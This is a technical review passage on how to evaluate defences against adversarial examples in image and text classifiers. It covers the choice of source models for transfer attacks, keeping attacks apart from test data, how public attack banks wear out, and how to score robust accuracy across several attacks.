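Building the bank on several source models reduces the advantage a defence gets from being unlike any one of them, but the choice of sources can still decide which defence ranks first. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested a group of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that included EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, and ViT-Base, a vision transformer. Their accuracy on clean images was nearly equal, at 68.05% and 68.15% respectively. The table gives their accuracy on attacks from four smaller source models, which were also adversarially trained.

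| Source model | EfficientNet-B7 (%) | ViT-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 11.75 | 21.50 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (convolutional) | 6.40 | 16.80 |
| MobileNetV2 (convolutional) | 12.45 | 19.60 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 27.80 | 6.90 |

With any of the convolutional sources, ViT-Base wins by 7 to 10 points. With the transformer as the source, it loses by 21.

The gradients explain why the source matters so much. Changes that raise the source model's loss harm the defended model only as far as they raise its loss too. For the fast gradient sign method with a small budget ε, the loss of the defended model $D$ changes by roughly

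$$\Delta L_D \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(g_{S,i})\, g_{D,i}$$

where $g_{S,i}$ and $g_{D,i}$ are the gradients of the source model's loss and the defended model's loss with respect to colour value $i$. Suppose that all the gradients of $D$ are the same size and that the two models agree on the sign for 75% of the values. Each disagreement cancels one agreement, so the attack raises the loss half as much as a direct attack would. If they agree on only 50% of the signs, the attack does no more than random noise.

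### Undefended and defended sources

Gray-box testers usually generate their attacks on undefended models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much this weakens the tests in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They used 181 image classifiers, 18 as sources for generating attacks and the other 163 as targets. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models for CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended models for ImageNet. They kept sources and targets separate because attacking a source model would have been a white-box attack.

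The evaluation used nine attacks, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. One was AutoAttack, run on the source models instead of the targets. The sources for each dataset were a set of undefended models and three defended ones, those with the lowest, median and highest accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The table gives error rates averaged over the nine attacks, with the median model as the defended source.

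| Dataset | Source | Errors of undefended targets (%) | Errors of defended targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None (clean images) | 5.98 | 12.28 |
| | Undefended | 77.41 | 14.82 |
| | Defended | 26.83 | 21.28 |
| ImageNet | None (clean images) | 24.22 | 28.34 |
| | Undefended | 57.43 | 30.04 |
| | Defended | 32.38 | 32.56 |

Attacks generated on undefended models did far more damage to undefended targets than those generated on defended models, but the latter did more damage to defended targets.

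VNI-FGSM was the most damaging attack on defended CIFAR-10 models. It is a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes many steps, carries momentum between steps and also uses gradients from nearby images. Defended models misclassified 12.28% of clean images. VNI-FGSM raised this error rate by 3.40 points, to 15.68%, when the source models were undefended, and by 17.19 points, to 29.47%, with the median defended source. The second increase is about five times the first, so a tester who used only undefended sources would wrongly think that the defences stopped almost every attack.

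Fenaux and colleagues put the underestimate at a factor of 3.73. Their figure is lower because they compare the best attack of each kind. The best attack from undefended sources was a different attack, OPS, which added 4.61 points, and 17.19 / 4.61 = 3.73. The corresponding factor on ImageNet is 2.15.

AutoAttack examples generated on undefended models caused 96.57% errors on undefended CIFAR-10 targets but only 13.87% on defended ones, 1.59 points above the defended targets' clean error rate. Examples generated on the median defended source added 12.77 points to the clean rate. Under the basic protocol, testers check that their attacks do serious damage to the base model. The attacks from undefended models would have passed this check easily, though they were nearly useless against the defended targets.

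All the defended models came from RobustBench, whose rules exclude most purifiers. The factor of 3.73 therefore mainly applies to networks with robust training. A purifier is usually followed by an ordinary classifier, so an undefended source model may match it better.

The pattern has exceptions. Even with the median defended source, the LGV attack caused a 91.89% error rate on undefended CIFAR-10 models. LGV trains the source model further at a high learning rate before using it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this extra training removes the source's robustness. The two weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they used undefended sources, but they barely raised the error rate with any source.

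How robust the defended source is seems to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack the other defended models. The correlation between the source's robustness and the damage was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack, and they concluded that robustness wasn't a significant factor. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a tester probably doesn't need to find the most robust model available.

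### Is it worth hiding that a model is defended?

If attackers do better by matching the target, a defender might gain by not revealing whether the model has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game. The defender picks an undefended or a defended model, the attacker picks an undefended or a defended source, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. If the defender keeps the choice secret, both sides choose at the same time (a Nash game). If the defender announces it, the attacker chooses second (a Stackelberg game). The payoffs for VNI-FGSM are:

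| Dataset | Attacker's source | Defender uses an undefended model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 |
| | Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| | Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended model has the lower error rate whatever the attacker does, so the defender should always use it. The attacker can work this out and will generate the attacks on a defended model. The error rate is therefore 29.47% whether or not the defender keeps the choice of model secret.

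On ImageNet, the defender has a reason to bluff. Announcing a defended model leads to an error rate of 36.41%. But an attacker who prepares for a defended model does slightly worse against an undefended one, with 34.84%, so the defender can gain by sometimes using an undefended model in secret. Let $q$ be the probability of doing so. The defender's best choice makes both sources equally good for the attacker:

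$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07% on either side. Secrecy lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 points, and only if the defender actually runs an undefended model about a fifth of the time.

Under attacks from the defended source, the undefended ImageNet models have an error rate only 1.57 points lower than the defended ones, and they owe this lead to their error rate on clean images, which is 4.12 points lower. The attacks add 10.62 points of error to the undefended models and 8.07 to the defended ones, so the defences do help.

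Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for every attack on both datasets. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy gave the defender no benefit on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They take the results as evidence that transparency can harm security. That is true in this model, but the harm is very small. By comparison, letting the attacker use defended sources at all gave the attacker 12.58 points on CIFAR-10.

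The only thing hidden from the attacker in these games is whether there is a defence. The games therefore don't measure how much an operator would gain by hiding which purifier a system uses. Tests of purifiers against informed attackers suggest that this gain can be far more than a point.

### Adversarially trained models as sources

Awad and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training each network design both ordinarily and adversarially. They used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as targets. They ran the MIG attack on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. MIG adds momentum to a method for finding the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

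| Source | Ordinary targets (%) | Adversarially trained targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The two studies agree about defended targets. Adversarially trained models look much more robust than ordinary ones when the attacks are generated on ordinary sources (48.1% against 32.9%), but much less robust when the sources are adversarially trained (13.2% against 26.6%). The adversarially trained source was stronger for all 32 pairs of source design and adversarially trained target.

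The two studies' results differ for undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources were somewhat better against these targets too. Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse, causing an error rate of about 30% on ImageNet, compared with 57% for undefended sources.

The budgets may explain much of this. Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of up to 2/255 and then attacked with changes eight times as large, which such networks can't withstand. The attack can therefore find perturbations that strongly disrupt the source and transfer to other models. Fenaux and colleagues allowed only 4/255 on ImageNet. At that size, an attack on a robust source often fails on the source itself, which leaves little to transfer. LGV's success with defended sources fits this explanation, if its extra training does make them less robust. But the first two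 studies also used different attacks and models, and neither varied the budget to test this.

The averages also don't show the effect of architecture. For 5 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target, the ordinary source produced stronger attacks than the adversarially trained one, mostly when the source and target had closely related architectures. For example, attacks from an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the larger DenseNet201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for attacks from an adversarially trained DenseNet121.

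Awad and colleagues think that attacks generated on adversarially trained models transfer well because these models rely on features that many models share. They looked at which pixels contributed most to the predictions of two versions of DenseNet121. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Disrupting the bird's shape should confuse many classifiers, while disrupting a particular texture may confuse only the model used to generate the attack. This explanation is plausible, but pictures like these do more to illustrate it than to test it.

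### Attacking copies of the defence

A defended source model can have a different defence from the target, but an attacker who knows the target's defence can train a source model with the same one. Ge, Chau and Li (2018), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, based a test on this attacker, who knows the defence, architecture, training data and training method but not the final parameters. They call the setting "translucent-box" and chose it partly because it is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

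They also object to the usual way of testing with copies, where the attacker trains one copy, attacks it and hopes for the best. A determined attacker could train many copies and discard attacks that are unlikely to work. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Train 16 classifiers with the same defence, differing only in the random choices made during training.
2. Use eight of them as sources, and search for one perturbation that fools all eight by adding their losses together.
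3. Set aside one of the remaining eight as the target and use the other seven for validation. Keep an example only if it fools at least five of the seven.
4. Try the examples that are left on the target. Repeat with each of the eight as the target and average the results.

Attacking eight source models at once raised the transfer rate, and the validation step raised it further, especially for small perturbations. Ge and colleagues describe both increases as significant but show them only in graphs.

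When the goal is to score a defence, leaving out the images that fail validation can inflate the attack's success rate. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images, 100 of the results pass validation and 90 of those fool the target. The success rate is 90% of the validated examples but 9% of all the images. Reporting just the 90% would repeat DEEPSEC's mistake with the 866 missing images. A tester can avoid this by making several altered versions of each image, using the validation models to pick the most promising one, and then scoring every image.

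Ge and colleagues compared defences by the share of examples that pass validation, for every combination of source and target. Their results show how much attacks gain from being generated on a copy of the defence. The table covers four defences on CIFAR-10 and perturbations with a Euclidean length between 0.4 and 0.8. (Two training images with the same label are about 18 apart on average.) Dropout switches off random neurons during training. MagNet rejects suspicious images and rebuilds the rest. Random Spiking, which Ge and colleagues proposed, replaces some neurons' outputs with random noise during training.

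| Defence of the target | Attacks from undefended sources that pass (%) | Attacks from sources with the same defence that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with dropout | 4.5 | 89.5 |
| MagNet | 1.1 | 52.3 |
| Random Spiking | 2.4 | 50.8 |
| Random Spiking with adversarial training | 0.6 | 33.0 |

If the attacks were generated on undefended models, all four defences would look nearly perfect, and only 4 points would separate the best from the worst. The gap is 56 points when the attacks are generated on copies of the defended models.

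A copy of the defence isn't always the strongest source. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, 26.9% of the smallest perturbations passed when both source and target used Random Spiking with dropout. When the source used Random Spiking with adversarial training instead, 58.6% passed. A tester who attacks only exact copies can therefore overestimate a defence.

### Matching the defences before comparing them

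Ge and colleagues also took a precaution that applies to any choice of sources. Many defences have a setting that trades accuracy on ordinary images for resistance to attacks, so the researchers adjusted these settings until the defences had similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, average error rates ranged from 4.4% for the undefended model to 6.3% for Random Spiking with adversarial training. To bring MagNet into this range, they made its detectors reject fewer images. The match isn't perfect, but it prevents a defence from winning simply by giving up a lot of clean accuracy.

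They also compared attacks by the size of the resulting perturbations rather than by the attack settings. Their attack, a version of Carlini–Wagner, has a confidence setting that controls by how large a margin the source model must predict the wrong label. The same setting produces perturbations of different sizes on different models. For defensive distillation on CIFAR-10, they had to multiply the setting by 40 because training had changed the scale of the model's scores. They therefore ran the attack at many settings, sorted the perturbations by Euclidean length and compared defences only within the same range of lengths.

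If a defence forces the attacker to make larger changes, sorting by length puts fewer examples in the lowest range, but the passing rate for that range leaves out the missing ones. A tester should therefore also report how many images the attack could alter successfully within each range. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed budget, which most attack banks use, as long as the tester scores every image.

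### Earlier versions of the same model

Training many copies of a model takes a lot of compute. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, used less by generating attacks on snapshots of a single network. They adversarially trained the network with the fast gradient sign method and saved a snapshot after every pass through the data. They then tested the best version of the network against the attacks from all the snapshots.

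The early snapshots produced the most damaging attacks, even though they are the least like the finished network. Adversarial training with a single-step attack often causes a network to mask its gradients. Early snapshots don't yet do this, so their gradients still lead to harmful perturbations.

Vivek and colleagues suggest reporting a model's lowest accuracy over all the snapshots. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's lowest accuracy was 56.09%. They also trained a network on attacks from its own earlier snapshots, and its lowest accuracy was 79.28%.

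That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new method trains on the same kind of attack that the test uses. The attacks were also single-step, which makes them easier to resist than PGD. On CIFAR-100, the new network's accuracy rose from 65.43% at a budget of 8/255 to 67.41% at 16/255. Accuracy under a good attack shouldn't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use all the smaller perturbations. Vivek and colleagues themselves describe this pattern in other networks as a fault, which they call label leaking.

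Snapshots are a useful way to get source models because they need no extra training. The developers of a defence can save them with almost no extra work, but an outside tester often can't get them, since most developers release only the finished model.

### Fooling every model in a class

Testers who attack eight copies or a series of snapshots are looking for perturbations that work on a model they haven't attacked. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) give a theoretical version of this problem in *Adversarial Example Games*. The attacker knows only that the target belongs to some class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks with a particular architecture, and wants an attack $A$ that works on whichever member it meets:

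$$\max_{A}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(A(x)),\, y)\big]$$

For any given attack, the inner part finds the classifier in the class with the lowest average loss $L$ on the altered images. The outer part chooses the attack that makes this lowest loss as high as possible. To approximate the solution, Bose and colleagues train a network to produce perturbations against a classifier that learns to resist them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the game has an equilibrium, so the attacker's best strategy guarantees a minimum loss against every classifier in the class.

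The guarantee covers only models in $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only ordinary ResNets, the attack might do little to a transformer, or to a ResNet with a purifier in front of it. Widening $\mathcal{F}$ extends the guarantee to more models but can also weaken it, because a single very robust member would lower the minimum.

A tester works with a short list of source models, not a whole class, but the formula still suggests combining their losses by taking the minimum rather than the sum. Suppose one perturbation gives two source models losses of 5.0 and 0.1, and another gives both a loss of 2.0. The sum favours the first, by 5.1 to 4.0. But with the usual classification loss, a loss of 0.1 means that the model still gives the correct label a probability of about 90%, so the first perturbation fools at most one of the two models. A loss of 2.0 means a probability of about 14%,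 so the second perturbation probably fools both, and the minimum favours it. Ge and colleagues add the losses, but their attack gives a perturbation no further credit for a model it has already fooled by a set margin, which limits the problem.

### Choosing sources and reporting by source

A workable rule is to include at least one source that resembles each kind of model under test:

1. Attack the base model, together with ordinary models from at least two families of architecture, such as convolutional networks and transformers.
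2. Add adversarially trained models from the same families. Undefended sources alone can make robustly trained models look several times harder to fool than they are.
3. Decide whether the attacker may know the defences. If so, train a fresh copy of every defence in the comparison and attack each copy. Doing this for only some of them would give those defences a harder test.
4. If validation models help to choose the attacks, keep them separate from both the sources and the targets.
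5. Keep adding sources until a new one fools the defended models on few images that the earlier sources had missed.

Evaluators should then test every defence against the attacks from every source, including those generated on copies of competing defences. Some of the strongest attacks on Random Spiking came from a source with a different defence.

The results table needs a row for each source and a column for each defence, with clean accuracy in the top row. A single average would depend on the mix of sources, just as DEEPSEC's averages depended on the mix of attacks. Averaged over the four sources in the opening example, ViT-Base leads EfficientNet-B7 by 16.2% to 14.6%. But three of the four sources are convolutional, and if the two families of source models count equally, EfficientNet-B7 leads by 19.0% to 13.1%. Their lowest scores, 6.9% and 6.4%, are almost the same, which suggests that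 neither is clearly more robust.

For each source model, the table should also list the assumptions about the attacker, since anyone can download an ordinary ResNet-50 but only an attacker who knows the defence can train a copy of it.

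## How should attacks be kept apart from the test data?

Building attacks on separate source models keeps them apart from the defended model, but not from the test images. When a paper describes its attacks, "generated separately" could mean that the attacker never used the defended model, or that the attacker developed the attack on data other than the final test inputs.

An attack can be independent of the defended model without being independent of the test data, and vice versa. In the basic gray-box protocol, the tester runs PGD on the base model, creating a perturbation for each test image without using the defended model. An attacker can also do the reverse, learning a perturbation from training images with full access to the defended model and then adding it to new test images.

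A tester can fairly run PGD on the test images, because a real attacker also has the image they want to alter. But if the tester chooses attack settings, such as the step size, the number of steps and the source models, by looking at results on the final test images, the attack will suit those images unusually well.

### Perturbations learned on other images

PGD starts from scratch on every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of changes that fools a model on most images, so an attacker can learn it once and add it to any new picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns as follows:

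1. Start with a perturbation of zero and a set of learning images.
2. Add the perturbation to the next image. If the model's prediction stays the same, find the smallest extra change that alters it.
3. Add this extra change to the perturbation and project the result back into the budget.
4. Keep going through the images until the perturbation changes the prediction on a chosen share of them.

They learned the patterns on 10,000 ImageNet training images, with a budget of 10 out of 255, and tested them on 50,000 other images. On GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, the pattern changed the prediction on 80.8% of the learning images and 78.9% of the new ones. For the other five networks, the rate was at most 1.4 percentage points lower on the new images.

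Moving the pattern to a different network weakened it much more. GoogLeNet's pattern changed only 39% to 46% of predictions on the other five networks. Separating these attacks from the target model therefore mattered far more than separating them from the test images.

The attacker does need enough learning images. With 500, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rate on GoogLeNet was just over 30%. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports that attacks improve significantly once the learning images outnumber the classes. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues got more from a small set by repeatedly adjusting the source model and the images slightly while learning the pattern, to make the model harder to fool. With 500 images, this raised the average success rate by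 12.1% over the best earlier method.

Even a universal attack can depend on the test data if the tester uses them to decide when to stop. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes an earlier attack that stops once its success on a held-out set no longer rises. If the tester also used those images for the final test, the reported success would be too high, because the attack would have stopped when it worked best on them.

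### Five uses of data

A benchmark uses data to train the defended model, train the source model, tune the attack, tune the defence and run the final test. Tuning the attack includes learning a universal perturbation, and tuning the defence includes setting a purifier's noise level or a detector's threshold. The table shows how sharing data between two of these uses is likely to affect measured robust accuracy.

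| Uses that share data | Likely effect on robust accuracy | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Training the defended model, final test | Too high, because the model may remember the correct labels | Defence |
| Tuning the defence, final test | Too high, because the designer picks settings that happen to suit these images | Defence |
| Tuning the attack, final test | Too low, because the tester picks attack settings that happen to suit these images | Attacker |
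| Tuning the attack, tuning the defence | Too high if the designer sees the attacks, too low if the attacker sees how the defence responds | Whoever sees the other's work |
| Training the defended model, training the source model | Lower, because attacks transfer better | Attacker |
| Training the defended model, tuning the defence | Lower, because settings chosen on remembered images may not suit new ones | Attacker |
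| Training the defended model, tuning the attack | Slightly higher, if the attack suits remembered images better than new ones | Defence |
| Training the source model, tuning the attack | Slightly higher, for the same reason | Defence |
| Training the source model, tuning the defence | Unclear, because the practice attacks may be stronger or weaker than the final ones | Neither clearly |
| Training the source model, final test | Unclear, because the source model may behave unusually on images it remembers | Neither clearly |

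The tester should use the final test images only for running attacks whose settings are already fixed and for the final test itself. The source and defended models can share training data, because real attackers may have that data, but the tester should list it as part of the attacker's knowledge.

### How much does the training data help an attacker?

The survey of attack papers suggested that access to the training data helps transfer attacks, but it mostly compared different methods. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) varied the amount of data directly. It tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST against two kinds of attacker, neither of which had access to the defended model's weights.

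Their "pure" black-box attacker has all the training images and labels, trains a source model on them and never queries the defended model. The attack is the same whatever the defence, as in an attack bank. The "adaptive" black-box attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training images, but discards their labels and queries the defended model for new ones. The attacker then makes altered copies of the images, labels those the same way, and trains a source model to reproduce the defended model's labels.

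Mahmood and colleagues report how much accuracy each defence gained over an undefended network. Adding the undefended network's accuracy to each gain gives the figures below, which are for CIFAR-10 under MIM, a many-step attack with momentum.

| Defence | Pure, 100% of data | Adaptive, 1% | Adaptive, 25% | Adaptive, 50% | Adaptive, 75% | Adaptive, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 25.9 |
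| BUZz-8 (several classifiers must agree) | 89.2 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| Odds (detector that adds noise) | 61.7 | 89.7 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| BaRT-4 (random transformations) | 44.5 | 73.3 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 45.7 | 44.3 |
| Feature Distillation (modified JPEG) | 39.4 | 75.7 | 45.1 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
| ComDefend (learned compression) | 36.4 | 90.2 | 67.5 | 35.9 | 32.9 | 34.3 |
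| Distribution classifier (random resizing) | 40.0 | 80.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| Error-correcting output codes | 38.1 | 93.3 | 41.4 | 28.1 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| ADP (ensemble of diverse networks) | 38.5 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 22.7 | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 38.5 | 77.5 | 33.9 | 18.5 | 14.9 | 13.5 |

Every defence did worse against an attacker with all the data than against one with 1% of it, and the ranking changed. Error-correcting output codes came second when the attacker had 1% of the data, scoring 93.3%. When the attacker had all the data, they scored 22.9%, slightly below the score with no defence. Testing only against attackers with little data could therefore lead someone to choose a defence that doesn't help against attackers with more.

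A defence's gain over an undefended network can also mislead. As the attacker got more data, BUZz-8's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, but its gain rose from 20.0 to 66.7 points, only because the undefended network's accuracy fell much further.

On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with a quarter of the data did nearly as well as one with more. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 13.5% as the attacker's share rose from 1% to 25%, and was about 11% with any larger share. However, an adaptive attacker with more images also sends more queries, so the experiment can't show how much of the attack's improvement came from the data alone.

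The pure attacker missed weaknesses that the adaptive one found. ADP and k-Winners-Take-All matched the undefended network against the pure attacker but did 11 and 12 points worse than that network against the adaptive attacker with the same data. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against the adaptive attacker, whichever attack method it used.

BUZz-8's high scores need some caution. It flags any image on which its classifiers disagree, and Mahmood and colleagues count a flagged attack as a success for the defence. It also lost 17.1 points of accuracy on clean images. Mahmood and van Dijk helped design BUZz, though they tested every defence against the same attackers. Flagging may also have weakened the adaptive attacker, who can't use flagged images to train the source model.

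Mahmood and colleagues tuned Feature Distillation on test data. To choose two compression settings, they tried 100 combinations and measured each on the clean test set and on 500 attacked images. This favours the defence, but it still lost 21.5 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and never gained more than 19.4 under attack, so the tuning doesn't threaten the conclusion that it works poorly. The same tuning would have been a serious problem if the defence had seemed to help by a small margin.

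### What may a defence see?

A text benchmark needs a rule on whether a defence may use the attacker's resources. Word-replacement attacks often draw on a list of synonyms, and some defences train a classifier to give the same answer for every synonym on a list. If the attack and the defence use the same list, the defender knows which replacements to expect.

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) barred attackers and defenders from sharing a list in their benchmark, TextDefender. They built each side's list from a different set of word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. They also measured the effect of allowing a shared list, using a news-article classifier and an attack called TextFooler.

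| Defence | Accuracy under attack, shared list (%) | Accuracy under attack, separate lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

RanMASK, which hides random words and needs no synonym list, scored 37.9% in the same test. All three defences did better than RanMASK with the shared list and worse with separate lists.

Even the separate lists overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. The three defences might score even lower against attacks that use a list with less overlap.

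TextDefender also shows that the two kinds of separation are independent. Li and colleagues kept the word lists apart, but their attacks query each defended model directly, so the attacks depend on the defence. Their rules also allowed one defence the advantage of training on examples from known attack algorithms, and it came second against TextFooler with 38.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this defence needs to know the attack beforehand.

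Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, avoid the problem of synonym lists by admitting only defences that don't need one. This makes the rule easy to enforce but excludes a whole class of defences. They also attack every example in each test set, because they think the usual small samples can give incomplete results.

They chose the learning rate by accuracy on separate validation data. Their own defence divides the model's scores by a "temperature" during training, which makes its predictions less confident. They fixed the base temperature at 10, partly to avoid overfitting to particular attacks, but they had also checked that value on adversarial examples. That check gives their defence some advantage, though probably a small one. On a set of film reviews, the defence raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3%, a gain too large for the choice of one setting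 to explain.

### How a public attack bank wears out

Once a bank is public, designers can test every new idea on it and keep whatever raises the score. Each designer may act honestly, but the scores will gradually rise faster than robustness.

Part of the rise is luck. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a defence on 1,000 stored images, and each version would get 60% right in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 64%. Versions of one defence tend to fail on the same images, so the real effect is smaller. Testing the chosen version on a new set of images would remove it.

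The larger problem is tuning defences to the stored attack methods, which new images alone don't fix. When Lin and colleagues added an attack that accounted for heavy JPEG compression to a bank of altered photographs, a JPEG defence's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 58.5%. The earlier attacks had accounted only for milder compression than the defence used.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a direct test of wear. They trained a network further on images altered with a fixed pool of ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the updated network. This new perturbation changed 76.2% of predictions, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the figure was 80.0%. Training on stored perturbations therefore gave limited protection against new ones. But the attacker had full access to the updated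 network when computing the new perturbation, so we can't tell from this result how much of the remaining weakness came from training on a fixed pool.

Benchmark organisers have several ways to slow the wear:

- **Hold back some types of attack.** Designers practise on some attack methods and face others in the final test. This would have exposed the version of FlowPure trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks, which did much worse against PGD. The remedy stops working once designers know the hidden methods.
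- **Hide the final images.** Designers can't train on images they don't have, though they can still prepare for the methods. Each published score also reveals a little about the hidden set, so organisers should limit how often a team can submit.
- **Regenerate the bank regularly.** New images and random starting points remove gains from luck, and new source models and attack methods can also reveal narrow tuning. The organisers have to rerun the older defences, because scores from different banks aren't comparable.
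- **Release the generating code.** Other researchers can then check the attacks and add new ones, but designers get an unlimited supply of practice examples.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) combines several of these measures in a bank of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers. Its creators built it to identify which attack produced a text, not to rank defences, but many of the same precautions apply. They published the training and validation sets and the code that generates the attacks, and they provide the test set on request. All attacks on the same original text go into the same set, so a detector can't be trained on one altered version and tested on another. However, they split the data by text and not by attack method, so the split doesn't test how well a detector handles new kinds of attack.

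TCAB also shows that regenerating a text bank requires people to check the altered texts, as well as rerunning the code. One attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a film review, which reverses the meaning. When Asthana and colleagues paid people to check a sample of the altered texts, only 67.6% still fit their original label. Without such checks, a benchmark would count a defended model's correct answer as an error when an attack had changed the text's meaning.

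Image banks with small perturbation budgets largely avoid this problem, so organisers can regenerate them more cheaply.

### A split for 10,000 test images

Suppose the organisers of an image benchmark have a training set and 10,000 separate test images. They could divide the test images like this:

| Part | Images | Who sees the attacked versions? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tuning | 1,000 | Organisers | Choosing step sizes, stopping points and source models |
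| Defence tuning | 2,000 | Everyone | Choosing noise levels, thresholds and other settings |
| Final test, first round | 3,500 | Organisers, until the round ends | Scoring each finished defence once |
| Final test, second round | 3,500 | Nobody until the organisers build the second bank | Scoring defences on new images and attacks |

With 3,500 images, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. Larger tuning parts would widen that margin. Lin and colleagues also kept a separate final set of 300 shop pages.

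The organisers should draw equal numbers of images from each class and keep near-identical photographs in the same part of the data. They should train the source models and learn any universal perturbations on the training set only, and state that the attacker has this data. For the defence-tuning part, they could publish attacks made with PGD and Carlini–Wagner on two source models. The final attack bank would add universal perturbations and attacks from a third source model of a different design.

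The order of work matters as much as the split. The organisers fix the attack settings and build the final bank before they run any defence on it. Designers submit finished defences before seeing any final scores. After the first round, the organisers publish that round's bank for practice, build a new one from the remaining 3,500 images and rerun the earlier defences on it.

If the 10,000 images come from a public test set such as CIFAR-10's, designers may have spent years choosing models by their accuracy on those images. Hiding the attacked versions can't undo that, so the organisers would need new photographs for the two final parts.

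## How should the results be scored and compared?

Running a defence on the final attack bank produces a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each image and a column for each attack. The organisers have to turn each grid into a score, and the method they choose can decide which defence wins.

### Combining several attacks

Suppose the bank holds $K$ attacked versions of each of $n$ images. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the defended model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. There are three obvious scores:

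$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ik}$$

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{single}} = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ik} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RA}_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{k}\ c_{ik}$$

- $\mathrm{RA}_{\text{average}}$ describes an attacker who picks an attack at random for each image.
- $\mathrm{RA}_{\text{single}}$ describes an attacker who knows which attack does most damage to this defence overall and always uses that one.
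- $\mathrm{RA}_{\text{image}}$ describes an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each image, perhaps by trying them all. An image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack.

The per-image score is never higher than the single-attack score, which is never higher than the average. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented test with ten images and two attacks:

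| Defence | Wrong under attack 1 | Wrong under attack 2 | Average | Worst single attack | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Images 1, 2, 3 | Images 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | Images 1, 2 | Images 3, 4 | 80% | 80% | 60% |

A seller who can upload a new photo whenever the last one fails will beat defence B on four images and defence A on three. If the seller has only one try and can't test the photos beforehand, B is the better defence.

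Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define error rates for the average and the per-image worst case. They find the average useful for studying trade-offs between kinds of perturbation, but prefer the worst case for security. Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring each image separately, but note that the single worst attack often gives nearly the same figure.

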